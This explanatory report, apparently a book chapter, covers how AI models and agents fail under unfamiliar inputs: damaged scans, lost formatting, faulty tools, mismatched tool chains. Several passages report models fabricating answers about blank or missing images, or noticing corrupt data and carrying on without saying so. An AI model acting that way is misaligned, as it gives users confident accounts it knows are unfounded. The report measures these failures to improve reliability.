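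*When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) describes a more sudden change. The developers had clean pages for validation, but the test pages were low-resolution scans with a diagonal watermark. They used a vision model to transcribe the scans and later had to repair the transcripts of 38 pages. Three transcripts were empty. In the other 35, the model had repeated itself in a loop, so a check for empty text would have missed them.

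Finally, the model answers. For the scanned invoice, it may receive the supplier's name and an instruction to extract the total, but no invoice text. It should report that the text is missing. In a silent failure, it returns a total anyway, perhaps copied from the order.

*MIRAGE* (2026) tested models from late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions about images that the researchers had removed. On average, the models confidently described visual details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. The researchers gave no extra instructions, and a prompt that tells the model to report missing files might reduce the rate.

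Some guesses are also right. According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), in an earlier experiment at least one frontier model correctly answered three quarters of the questions without the images. Similarly, a system that never reads a monthly rent invoice may pay the correct amount until the rent changes.

An agent may recover, because it can notice that the text is missing and open the page as an image. Lin and colleagues measured how often nine models did this. When the task required it, GPT-6-Astra always obtained an image or an OCR reading of a relevant page. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheaper model, did so in 43% to 75% of cases, depending on the task.

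The systems sometimes found the right page but copied it incorrectly. Among transcriptions of eligibility rules that were otherwise nearly word for word, Lin and colleagues found 308 with an altered number and 167 with an altered comparison, such as "> 100 meters" for "≥ 100 meters". At most 3.6% of the failing runs on any task were failures to run properly, so most failures were silent.

A second check against the source helped. When a fresh session of a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, audited the first draft, the F1 score for eligibility rules rose from 72.2% to 82.3%. (F1 combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model reports. It is high only if both are high.)

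### Photographed pages

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) isolates the effect of image quality. The researchers generated 1,475 pages, including invoices, contracts and medical records, and made three versions of each. One was clean, one had simulated damage such as uneven lighting or photocopying marks, and one had gone through a real camera or a screenshot with social-media compression. Because the content stayed the same, differences in score between versions reflect image quality. The score runs from 0 to 100 and averages the results for text, formulas and tables.

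The researchers tested 58 models. General vision-language models, which accept both images and text, lost less performance on average than systems built specifically to read documents.

| Type of model | Average loss, simulated damage | Average loss, real capture |
|---|---|---|
| General vision-language models | 1.84 | 9.30 |
| Specialists that read the page in one step | 4.14 | 12.99 |
| Specialists that analyse the layout first | 5.17 | 14.23 |
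| All 58 models | 3.34 | 11.61 |

The specialist model TeleOCR had the highest score on clean pages, 87.16, but fell to 69.08 on real captures. Gemini 3.6 Flash fell only from 79.97 to 75.73 and moved from sixth place to first. A company that chose its model by testing on clean PDFs might therefore have the wrong one if its suppliers start sending photographs.

Average scores can hide serious errors. One model changed the total on a clean bill of lading from $426,370 to $420,370, although it copied the amount in words correctly. On a page of 2,000 characters, one wrong digit lowers the text score by only 0.05 points. Another model omitted "Hazelnut" from a dish on a photographed menu, which could be dangerous for someone with an allergy. The researchers acknowledge that they need better measures of such omissions. They found 83 of the real captures very hard to read, but excluding these left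 the rankings largely unchanged.

Scanning seems to do little harm. In *Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026), specialised models read flat, evenly lit scans almost as accurately as digital originals, but made more errors on curved paper and pages photographed at a slant. The main danger for the wholesaler's scanned invoices is probably that the system never processes the image. Correcting photographs before the system reads them can help. *DocPTBench* (2025) reports that one error measure for the parser Dolphin rose from 20.5 to 57.5 on photographed English pages, then fell to 27.3 after software flattened the images.

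### Lost colours and tracked changes

A converter can also lose information while preserving every word. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) examined more than 6,400 Word files containing policies and procedures. About a third had deliberate red text or highlighting, and 10.3% had it on a sentence that stated an obligation. The researchers then converted 76 documents in several ways and told a model to list the requirements that each document's author had singled out. They took the correct answers from the formatting data in the original files.

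The F1 score was 0.690 with the researchers' own converter, which keeps colours and labels their likely meaning. It was 0.150 with docling, a mainstream converter, and 0.075 with plain text. No converter reported an error. When the researchers removed one kind of formatting at a time, only colour and highlighting made a measurable difference. Bold, for example, was too common to mark anything as special.

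Zhao and colleagues argue that a model guesses when it can't see the formatting, but their figures only partly support this. With docling, the model wrongly listed 4.3% of the unmarked requirements, compared with 1.1% with their own converter. With plain text, it wrongly listed only 0.5%, because it listed very little. The researchers also chose a task that depends on formatting, so the scores don't measure the harm to tasks where colour doesn't matter.

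Tracked changes are a clearer danger. In a small sample of 28 revisions, plain-text conversion lost the revised value entirely in 16 cases and kept only the outdated value in three. If the value were a price, a model reading the converted file could quote the old price because the new one was missing.

### Changed data formats

Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, tested a different kind of change. They started with 420 IT problems and used them to create four office tasks, such as summarising a support case and filling in a form from a request. They then changed the prompts for 11 models in one way at a time. The format tests changed the format of the answer rather than that of the incoming file, as would happen if the wholesaler's accounting software suddenly required XML instead of JSON. (Both are standard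 ways of structuring data.)

The robustness score is

score = 100 × (1 − c × q)

Here c is the share of prompts where the change altered the answer's content, and q is the share of those altered answers that also differed in quality. If half the answers change and 30% of those differ in quality, the score is 85. Even when the researchers ran an identical prompt twice, the average score was only 94.3, because models vary from run to run. Changing the answer format lowered the average to 84.0, but the results for individual models varied much more.

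| Model | JSON | YAML | XML | Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 90.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 92.0 | 58.0 | 90.6 | 96.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 85.6 | 87.2 | 35.0 | 86.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.7 | 79.4 | No valid output | 74.2 |

Ministral 3 8B came third overall, and neither that result nor its JSON score would have led a user to expect problems with YAML. Gemma's failure with XML would at least be noticed, because the receiving software would reject the output.

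A low score doesn't always mean worse answers, because q counts improvements as well as declines. GPT 4.1 generated the test cases and judged most of the answers, and it was also one of the models tested, finishing second. The failures on single formats are more convincing than small differences in the ranking.

Moving sections of the prompt around lowered scores more than changing its format did. The average drop was 18.0 points, compared with 8.8 for typing errors, altered punctuation and similar edits. *Brittlebench* (2026) also found that small surface changes to a prompt lowered scores. Word-level changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores about as much as those of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so these results are better evidence that each format needs its own test than of how today's leading models would score.

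### Do systems notice and stop?

A blank image should be an easy case, although no detector can recognise every kind of unfamiliar input. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, gave nine open-weight models questions with blank images, for a total of 9,000 pairs of model and question. The models refused to answer in 47.8% of the pairs. In another 28.1%, the tests indicated that the model had registered the blank image, but it made up an answer. Four fifths of these invented answers contained no sign that the image was blank.

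A model can therefore detect a problem internally and still answer. The models differed widely, with the Qwen3-VL models refusing in 93% to 98% of pairs and Pixtral-12B answering in 72%.

Training can help, but it can also introduce new errors. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* trained models to answer questions only when the image was correct. The training paired questions with the correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of a similar kind and an unrelated image. This eliminated invented answers to blank images. Most of the remaining errors were on wrong images of a similar kind, which for the wholesaler would mean another supplier's invoice attached to the right order. The models also started refusing some valid images, which would add to the clerk's work.

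Companies often monitor the incoming data as well as the model. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) that measures of how far the data have moved correlate only weakly with the decline in a model's performance. Lohn similarly noted in 2020 that recognising an input as unfamiliar gives little indication of how the model will behave on it. Hodge and colleagues therefore want developers to plan both the detector and the response to an alarm, including the immediate action, an assessment of the effect and a repair. One possible response is to hand control to a person, but Lohn notes that this becomes less useful as systems become more automated.

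Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, measures another kind of abstention with its AA-Omniscience test. The test records how often a model guesses on factual questions it can't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

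However, unfamiliar facts and unfamiliar formats test different abilities. AA-Omniscience tests whether a model recognises that it lacks the answer. A model that misreads $426,370 as $420,370 has an answer, and nothing seems to be missing. A low guessing rate on facts is therefore no evidence that a model reads damaged pages correctly, and only weak evidence that it will stop at a blank page.

### Shifts that nobody listed in advance

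In most of these experiments, the researchers could test only the shifts they thought of, which can leave problems undetected. Zhao and colleagues set out to study silent losses in conversion, but their own converter was omitting headers, footnotes and document properties without warning. They discovered this only when they ran 326 questions that Microsoft had written for its own benchmark. Fixing the omissions raised their score from 0.853 to 0.959.

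Many experiments also test only part of a system. Bogavelli and colleagues gave the models text directly, so no parser could lose a column. But the parser can make a large difference. *FATHOMS-RAG* (2025) compares pipelines on questions that require images or tables from several documents. Models in a text-only pipeline rarely scored above 0.29, while the strongest models reached 0.55 in a pipeline with OCR. Conversely, a test of parsing alone doesn't show whether a later check would have stopped the wrong payment.

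Leest and colleagues study models that use tables of data to predict outcomes, such as which customers of a music service will cancel. They start with a shift that operators have already observed. Operators don't learn the correct answers until weeks later, so they can't measure current accuracy directly. But they can recreate the new conditions in old records whose outcomes they know.

To do this, they need to know what caused the shift, because different causes can look the same. Recorded listening falls if customers lose interest, and those customers are more likely to cancel. It also falls if software fails to match customers with their listening records and fills the gaps with zeros, but then the risk of cancelling hasn't changed.

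The method treats these causes separately. Operators use logs to measure how often a data pipeline fault occurs, then introduce it into the old records at the same rate. To account for a change in the customers, they weight each old record by P_new(a)/P_old(a), where a stands for the features the fault has not affected, so that the old records resemble the new mix of customers. They then run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes, using these weights.

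The same approach can help decide whether a repair is worthwhile. Suppose the wholesaler's model misclassifies 2% of domestic invoices and 10% of foreign ones, and a broken lookup doubles both rates. If the foreign share jumps from 20% to 50%, the error rate is 12% with the fault and 6% without it, so a repair would lower it by six percentage points. A test on the old mix of invoices would show a reduction of only 3.6 points.

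Leest and colleagues tested the method on 15 real datasets after introducing faults such as missing fields, outdated records and changed category codes. The table shows how far the accuracy estimates were from the true accuracy, in percentage points, when data were missing.

| What the test recreates | Twelve benchmark datasets | Customer cancellations | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (assumes no change) | 3.38 | 13.45 | 6.71 |
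| Change in population only | 2.54 | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| Data fault only | 2.69 | 12.32 | 5.60 |
| Both | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.46 |

Recreating both changes generally gave the best estimates, but assuming no change came closest for the F1 score on loan defaults with missing data.

The researchers also followed the cancellation model through twelve weeks of data containing five added faults. In week 6, the most conspicuous fault was a failed lookup that affected many customer profiles, but repairing it would have helped little. The most useful repair would have been correcting a payment code.

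In week 8, the method missed a sharp drop in performance. The drop occurred even without the added faults, and the cancellation rate nearly doubled at the same time. Leest and colleagues don't know the cause. The weighting assumes that customers who look alike on the unaffected features still behave as they did before, so the method would miss a sudden change in their behaviour.

The tests were also easier than real incidents. The researchers created the faults and, in the main experiments, assumed that monitoring had identified them correctly. When monitoring identified only some of four simultaneous faults, the estimates were less accurate. Engineers must also decide beforehand what to log, so they still need some idea of what might go wrong.

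The idea could extend to the scanned invoices, although Leest and colleagues didn't test models that read documents. If the wholesaler's system logged how much text it extracted from each file, an operator could see that, say, 8% of Monday's invoices had come out blank. The operator could then delete the text from 8% of last month's invoices, run them through the system again and count how many wrong totals it queued for payment.

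## Fault-injection tests of agents and their tools

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault and watching the effect. A simple example is blanking the text of old invoices to see what the system then pays. With agents, researchers mostly inject faults into tool calls, because a missing or false reply from a tool can cause errors in every later step.

### How an injector works

An injector is a program that sits between the agent and a tool. It imitates each to the other, so neither needs any changes. Suppose the wholesaler's agent calls the currency converter to convert $1,250 to euros. The injector receives the request first. It can forward the request unchanged, return an error without contacting the converter, hold the request for 30 seconds, or never answer. To produce a silent failure, it forwards the request and changes a digit in the converter's reply. It also logs each fault,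 so researchers can see what the agent did next.

Researchers choose the kind of fault, how long it lasts and which calls it affects. They usually time the faults with a random number generator that starts from a fixed seed, so that the same series of calls gets the same faults. An agent that makes different calls on a second run may still encounter different faults.

The injector reproduces what the agent would see, not the underlying cause. An expired licence and a badly configured server may both appear to the agent as "access denied".

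An early benchmark, Gupta's ReliabilityBench (January 2026), injected timeouts, changes in data format and rate limits (refusals to serve more than a set number of requests). Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. Three later studies give more detail, and their results seem at first to conflict on how well agents cope.

### Faults modelled on bug reports

The results of a fault-injection test depend heavily on which faults the researchers inject. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tried to base this choice on reported failures. They collected 57,240 discussion threads, mostly bug reports and proposed code changes, from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers. A language model then sorted the threads by the type and duration of the failure. About three quarters described no failure. The researchers used the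 13,824 threads with a clear type and duration to set how often their injector, MCP-Injector, would select each fault.

In the resulting mix, 71.2% of faults are error messages, 19.1% are wrong or malformed replies, and 9.7% are replies that come late or never. By duration, 91.3% of faults are permanent, 8.0% are intermittent, and 0.75% are transient.

The mix almost certainly contains too many permanent faults, because people report a tool that fails every time but rarely a connection that dropped once and came back. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their mix as a stress profile. They also say its shape is similar to that found in a study of 520 software faults from 18 space missions. In that study, however, only 61.4% of the faults were reliably repeatable.

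The experiment used 25 tasks, two open-weight models (gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B) and three agent frameworks, the software that runs an agent's loop. Each combination ran three times without the injector, three times with the injector passing everything through, and three times with faults, for 1,350 runs in total. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 10. When it injected no faults, the injector made no significant difference to the scores.

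With faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23. Depending on the model and framework, 88% to 97% of runs with faults still ended in an answer, compared with 95% to 100% of runs without. Among tasks that agents finished under both conditions, the score fell from 8.26 to 3.53, so counting only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the decline.

Much of the drop was unavoidable because the injector picks a fault at the agent's first tool call and, if the fault is permanent, applies it to every later call to any tool. Permanent error messages made up 65.6% of the fault mix. An agent that met one had no working tools for the rest of the run, so it could not fetch live data. A task about trends in video games, which needed live data, lost 97% of its score, while a unit-conversion task, which a model can do from memory, lost 19%.

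The scoring also penalised some sensible behaviour. In one run, an agent scored zero on every measure after reporting that it couldn't use a map search and offering to try another approach. In another, an agent converted units from memory without calling any tool and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task, though only 1.2 for its use of tools. The wholesaler would prefer an agent that admits the converter is down, which delays a payment, to one that recalls an exchange rate from memory and may pay the wrong amount.

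Iannillo and colleagues conclude that "scale does not purchase fault tolerance", since the larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. It also finished slightly fewer of the runs with faults, 91.1% against 95.6%, although that difference could be due to chance. Their estimate is too imprecise to exclude a moderate advantage for either model, and both models come from one family. The test also could rarely show whether one model was better at recovering, because most of the faults left no means of recovery. It therefore provides little evidence about how today's leading models would handle a fault they could work around.

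### Explicit and silent, brief and lasting

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave agents more opportunity to recover. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks. In 100 tasks, the agent must follow one fixed chain of calls. In the other 300, at least one step has a substitute, such as a second weather service. A fault injector makes a chosen step fail, and every model gets the same false reply or error message for a given task.

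Each fault is either explicit or silent ("implicit" in Zhu and colleagues' terms), and either transient or permanent. The agent can succeed after a transient fault by calling the tool again, but after a permanent one it must find a substitute, or stop and report the problem if none exists.

The researchers ran every model with a standard prompt and with one that warned of possible tool failures. The table shows the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of three proprietary models in the test. Without faults, it succeeded on about 77% of tasks.

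| Fault | Example | Standard prompt | Prompt with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, transient | "Service Temporarily Unavailable", once | 49.0% | 75.5% |
| Explicit, permanent | "Tool Permanently Removed" | 27.0% | 39.5% |
| Silent, transient | A negative price, once | 5.8% | 27.8% |
| Silent, permanent | A negative price every time | 6.0% | 25.3% |

Silent faults did by far the most harm, even though Zhu and colleagues told the language model that generated the false replies to make the errors obvious to a reader. One type of false reply gave the weather in Tokyo when the agent had asked about Beijing, and another confirmed a booking without giving a booking number. The clerk at the wholesaler would probably catch most of these. A plausible but wrong exchange rate, or a search filter that has no effect, would be much harder to notice.

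In one case that Zhu and colleagues describe, a model detected that a tool's data were corrupt but still went on to the next step. Some models similarly detect that an image is blank and then describe it anyway.

### How far a warning helps

Zhu and colleagues' results show that prompting addresses a good part of the difficulty of recovering from faults, although they describe recovery as "a distinct bottleneck unaddressed by model scaling or prompting". Averaged over the four kinds of fault, the warning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 21.9% to 42.0%, closing more than a third of the gap to its fault-free rate. For explicit, transient faults, it closed nearly all of the gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on silent, transient faults rose even more, from 6.8% to 43.3%.

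Even with the warning, both models failed more than half of the tasks with each of the other three kinds of fault. These results come from only one warning prompt, however, and a warning written for particular tools might work better.

Part of the improvement may come from clearer rules rather than better recovery. The standard prompt told agents to complete every part of the task, but the scoring rewarded them for stopping when a necessary step had become impossible. The warning told them to stop in that case. It also advised them to check whether replies made sense and mentioned that other combinations of tools might work.

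With explicit, permanent faults, Gemini's success rate rose from 9% to 60% on tasks without a substitute, where stopping was correct. Its average on tasks with a substitute stayed at about 37%. The warning evidently helped Gemini recognize when to stop, but not find another route. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on both types of task, from 6% to 21% without a substitute and from 34% to 46% with one. With silent, permanent faults, Gemini also improved on tasks with a substitute, from about 10% to 27%, so the advice to check replies may have helped there.

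The claim about scaling has firmer support in the data, but it rests on only six open-weight models. Among these, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of 17.9 percentage points in the success rate without faults, but only 4.9 points in the rate of recovery from faults. The models came from several developers, so they differed in more than size. Most also recovered from silent faults so rarely that differences between models would be hard to see in those results.

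### Brief, visible faults

The third study's results on tools are much more encouraging. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which can require browsing the web and reading files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

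The injector triggered a fault on 20% of calls. Ninety percent of the faults were timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network failures. The rest were truncated, malformed or empty replies. Each model's score was its accuracy with faults divided by its accuracy without them, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 on the customer-service tasks and high on GAIA.

Changes to the format of the tools' data also did little harm overall. Most agents adapted when, for example, the injector changed "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM" or renamed a field from "flight_number" to "flightNumber".

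Rewording the user's request caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where several models lost considerable accuracy. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite requests the way people often type, with abbreviations, small mistakes and no capital letters. They find it counterintuitive that models can handle technical failures but do worse when a request is reworded. They suggest that a misreading does less damage in customer-service tasks, which allow only a few valid actions, than on the open web, where an agent may start an entirely different search. Some rewritten requests may also have changed the task. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to preserve all the information, but the only filtering they describe removed formatting debris and very short texts.

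The fault test was gentler than a rate of 20% suggests. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the injector itself makes up to three attempts to recover before it returns a fault to the agent. These succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of calls on which the agent sees a fault is therefore

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2%. In a task with ten calls, only about one run in five would contain a visible fault, and the agent's next call would nearly always work. The researchers describe the attempts as retries by the agent, so the program they ran may differ from the pseudocode. If it matches, the high scores are partly due to the injector's own retries.

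### Why the three results differ

The table compares the three tests. The last row divides performance with faults by performance without them.

| | Iannillo and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Rabanser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults that announce themselves | 71% | Half | About 90% |
| Duration | 91% permanent | Half permanent | Usually over by the next call |
| Measure | A language model's rating | Task completed, or stopped when impossible | Correct answer or correct final database |
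| Models | Two open-weight models | Nine models from 2026 | 15 models from 2024 to 2026 |
| Performance kept | 40% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 28%, or 55% with a warning | Near 100% for most in customer service, somewhat lower on GAIA |

The studies mostly agree where they test similar faults. Nearly all the faults in the last column were explicit and transient. With such faults in ToolMaze, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 99% of its fault-free performance when it was given a warning. Even without a warning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, succeeded on 68.0% of tasks with such faults and 69.8% of tasks without them.

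The results still differ somewhat. Without a warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept only 64% of its performance under the same brief, visible faults. The agents in ToolMaze had to handle faults themselves, whereas the injector in the other test may have resolved most faults before they reached the agent. Prompt wording may also have contributed to the difference.

An operator therefore needs to know which kind of fault a tool is likely to have. Whether a fault counts as transient or permanent also depends on the task. If the wholesaler's bank goes offline for an hour, the fault is transient for the bank's engineers but permanent for an agent whose payment run takes five minutes. The agent will do better to stop and report the problem than to keep trying.

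### When to try again

Retrying makes sense if the fault is likely to clear and repeating the request does no harm. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability r, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. With r = 0.5, the chance that three attempts all fail is 12.5%. If the tool no longer exists, r is zero and every retry will fail.

Iannillo and colleagues saw an agent call the same failing tool at least three times in a row in 38 of the 450 runs with faults. One agent retried a failing tool 12 times. Another agent, refused by all three of its tools, wrote in its reasoning, "Might be permission issue; perhaps we cannot get data. Could stop," but continued until it ran out of turns.

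In tests by Iannillo and colleagues, agents called the same tool again after 21% of faults, switched to another tool after 57% and stopped using tools after 22%. These counts don't clearly support the researchers' conclusion that agents treat every failure as temporary. Agents switched tools after 68% of faults in the one framework that drew up a new plan after each round, compared with 33% in the other two. Switching makes sense when only one tool has failed, but it was useless in the many runs where every tool was down.

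In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found that models retried failed calls too rarely. They gave six open-weight models a clearly temporary error, such as a dropped connection. Five of the models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did.

### When a retry pays twice

Retrying a tool call can be dangerous when the call changes something. Suppose an agent instructs a bank to pay a supplier. The bank makes the payment, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees the same timeout it would see if the instruction had never reached the bank. If it retries, the bank pays the supplier twice. If 1% of 10,000 payments time out, and half of those have already gone through, automatic retries would produce 50 double payments.

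Woo and colleagues make the same point about timeouts in general and cite a finding that blind retries duplicate writes when tools have side effects. So they count retrying as the right response to a temporary error only when it is safe to repeat the call.

None of the three fault-injection studies appears to test for this danger. In the injectors as described, a call that returns an error or gets no answer never reaches the real tool, so retrying it cannot duplicate anything. An agent that retries every failed payment could do well in all three tests and still pay suppliers twice in operation. To test for this, an injector would have to forward the payment, discard the confirmation and count how many payments the bank received.

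A common protection is idempotency, which means that repeating a request has the same effect as making it once. "Set this invoice's status to paid" and "delete invoice 4417" are both idempotent, although repeating the deletion may return a "not found" error that the agent mistakes for a failure. "Pay €1,250" and "delete the oldest invoice" are not idempotent, because each repeat makes another payment or deletes another invoice.

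A bank can make payments idempotent by accepting a unique key with each instruction and storing the key with the result. If a second instruction arrives with the same key, the bank returns the stored result and doesn't pay again.

This works only if the repeated instruction carries the original key. Conventional software often resends a stored request unchanged, but an agent's model writes a new tool call each time. The agents that Iannillo and colleagues observed often changed small details when they retried. If the software around the agent creates a new key for every call, the bank will treat the retry as a separate payment. Basing the key on the invoice number avoids this, but the system then needs another way to distinguish part-payments on the same invoice from retries.

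Keys also give no protection if the agent switches tools. If it sends the payment through a second bank after the first one times out, the second bank has no record of the key, so the supplier may be paid twice. ToolMaze counts switching to a substitute as the correct response to a permanent fault. That is reasonable for a weather service, but an agent should check whether the first payment went through before it switches banks.

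An idempotency key also does not correct a wrong request. If a faulty converter produced the wrong amount, the key only prevents the bank from paying it more than once.

### How the error reaches the model

The same error can lead a model to act differently depending on where the error appears in the conversation. Normally, the failed call and the tool's reply stay in the record, and the model reads them before choosing its next step. Woo and colleagues compared this with several alternatives on 13 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They fixed their plans before collecting data and ran the models so that identical input gave identical output, so random variation could not explain the differences.

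One alternative added a sentence of advice to the tool's reply, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed" for a temporary fault. Another removed the failed exchange and put a note about it in the user's message. A third kept the exchange and added the note after it as a new user message.

Removing the exchange caused serious problems for Llama models when the right response was to stop. Keeping it and adding a new message avoided these problems, though this was not the best method for every model. Woo and colleagues then built the method into the software that runs the models and tested it on ToolMaze. The success rate on tasks with explicit errors rose by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion.

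The method produced no measurable gain on Kraishan's set of 24 tasks, which mix visible failures with silently corrupted replies. The software can detect a failure only from an error flag or the wording of the reply, so it adds no note to a reply that looks normal.

The advice also includes the correct action, so the experiment measures how well a model follows advice, not whether it can diagnose a fault itself. Models did even better when they were given the exact kind of fault instead of the software's guess. Tool developers could therefore help by writing error messages that state whether the fault is temporary and whether the requested action happened. Unlike a bare timeout, a bank's message that no payment went through would give the agent a reason to try again.

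Earlier experiments cited by Woo and colleagues also found that such details matter. In models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, a record of the failed call raised the probability of repeating it from 6% to 54%. Having the surrounding software describe the failure removed about three quarters of that effect. In another experiment, monitors checked the outcome of each tool call. When an outcome broke a rule, they attached a notice naming the rule and the tools available for recovery. This raised the success rate on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. Such a monitor could also flag a faulty reply that looks successful, but only if the reply breaks a rule that someone has written.

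### Faults outside the tools

Like an agent's tools, its model is often a remote service, and the network connection to it can fail. AgentChaos (August 2026) injects faults into that connection. Woo and colleagues report that these faults lowered the share of tasks that agents solved on the first attempt by up to 50 percentage points. A warning in the prompt can't help if the model's reply never arrives, so the software around the model has to detect the failure and decide whether to try again. Testing only the tools can therefore miss a serious weakness.

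In systems with several agents, faults can also affect the messages between them. The wholesaler might have one agent read invoices and another make payments. In 2025, Owotogbe proposed a framework for injecting communication failures into such systems. A timeout can detect a lost message, just as it can detect a tool that never responds. An altered message is more dangerous because the paying agent may accept the wrong total without checking it.

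Rabanser and colleagues list this as an open research question and warn that an agent can accept as fact something the previous agent made up. Having several agents vote on the total may not help much, because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. The payment software could provide a more independent check by comparing the total with the original order before sending any money.

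## Tests of tools that work alone and fail together

Fault-injection tests cover broken tools, but agents can also fail when every tool works, because developers usually test tools one at a time and agents use them in sequence. Suppose the wholesaler's agent has long used one tool to search for hotels and another to book rooms that employees chose themselves. One day, someone asks it to find a hotel and book a room. Neither tool is new, but the booking tool now receives a price from the search tool, and the model reads an out-of-distribution combination of replies that never came up in testing.

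Microsoft Research's September 2025 survey *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* introduced the term "tool-space interference" for cases where tools that are reasonable on their own make an agent less effective when they are present together.

Testing every combination of tools is impractical. Ten tools can form 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered chains of three different tools, and forty can form 40 × 39 × 38 = 59,280. At one minute per chain, testing all 59,280 would take 41 days without a break. Longer chains and different inputs would add many more tests. Forty is a realistic number of tools. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found a median of eight tools per server among 195 working MCP servers, so five typical servers would provide forty.

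### A booking in the wrong currency

The wholesaler allows €1,200 for a buyer's hotel at a trade fair. The search tool returns a price of 1,080 without a currency, though its documentation specifies US dollars. At $1.20 to the euro, the room costs €900. The agent passes 1,080 to the booking tool, which prepays that amount in euros. The agent then sends the same number to the accounting tool, which compares it with the card charge and finds a match.

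All three calls return success, and each tool did what its developer intended. The price passes a format check, and it passes the budget check because 1,080 is less than 1,200, but the wholesaler has overpaid by €180.

Dates can go wrong in the same way. If one tool writes the day first and the next reads the month first, 3 April becomes 4 March. In a 365-day year, the swap produces an impossible date on 221 days, which would probably cause an error message. On 12 days, such as 5 May, it makes no difference. On the other 132, it produces a valid but wrong date. A test that used 25 April would expose the problem, but one that used 5 May would pass.

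*Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (Ma, Xue et al., 2026) measures how common such mismatches are in ComfyUI, a program in which users connect image-generation components from many developers. A language model classified more than 10,000 issue reports and discussion threads and identified 753 failures in which ComfyUI accepted every connection but the components were incompatible. In 237 of these (31.5%), the run finished without reporting an error. For example, a decoder built for one family of models can accept data from another because both use four channels, but the resulting image has corrupted colours.

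An early mismatch can affect many later steps. In one *SaaS-Bench* (2026) task that spans three business applications, Claude Opus 4.6 entered a client's contact person as the customer instead of the company. Two invoices, a payment and a journal entry all depended on that record.

### Tools with the same name

Microsoft Research found 775 tools with colliding names on 1,470 MCP servers. The most common name was "search", which appeared on 32 servers. OpenAI's software kit for building agents stops with an error when two names collide, while Claude Code adds a prefix to tell the tools apart.

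Adding a server's name to a tool's name helps only if the software uses that prefix to select the tool. According to *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), the code editor Cursor added these prefixes, but when two tools shared a name, it ran the one that came first in its list, even if the model had chosen the other. Adding a server at the top of the configuration file could therefore redirect calls that had previously worked.

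*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found repeated tool names on about 73% of 10,831 servers, but a collision matters only if an agent connects to both servers, and the model can also use the tools' descriptions to choose between them. When Afsar compared names and descriptions together, no tool closely resembled one on another server. This comparison counted shared words, so it would miss tools that do the same job but are described in different words. In a much larger collection of 367,174 tools, *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) found groups of tools with the same name and similar descriptions but often different parameters.

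### Replies that don't fit

A model can take in only as much text at once as fits in its context window. Microsoft Research measured the length of replies from 1,312 tools. The median was 98 tokens, but one tool averaged 557,766, more than GPT-5's window of 400,000. A tool like this can pass every test when run alone and still leave the agent no room for the next tool's reply.

Cutting long replies prevents the overflow but can cause silent failures. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that searches recordings of Linux systems for the causes of faults. The software around the model cut each long reply at a fixed length. It cut 3,827 of 11,189 replies, and every cut left invalid JSON, although no prompt filled more than 6% of the context window. Among the cut replies, one field reached the model in 99.3% of calls, but a field later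 in the same text reached it in only 4.7%.

The agent could often work around the loss. When the researchers put the cut back into a repaired version of the agent, the agent found the cause in 15 of 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 without the cut. But it made a median of 68 tool calls with the cut, up from 53 without it. In a recording from a larger system, the cut removed all the records that pointed to the cause, and the agent had no other way to find it. The agent succeeded in none of five runs with the cut and three of six without it. These samples are small, but they suggest that the harm depends on whether another tool can supply the missing data.

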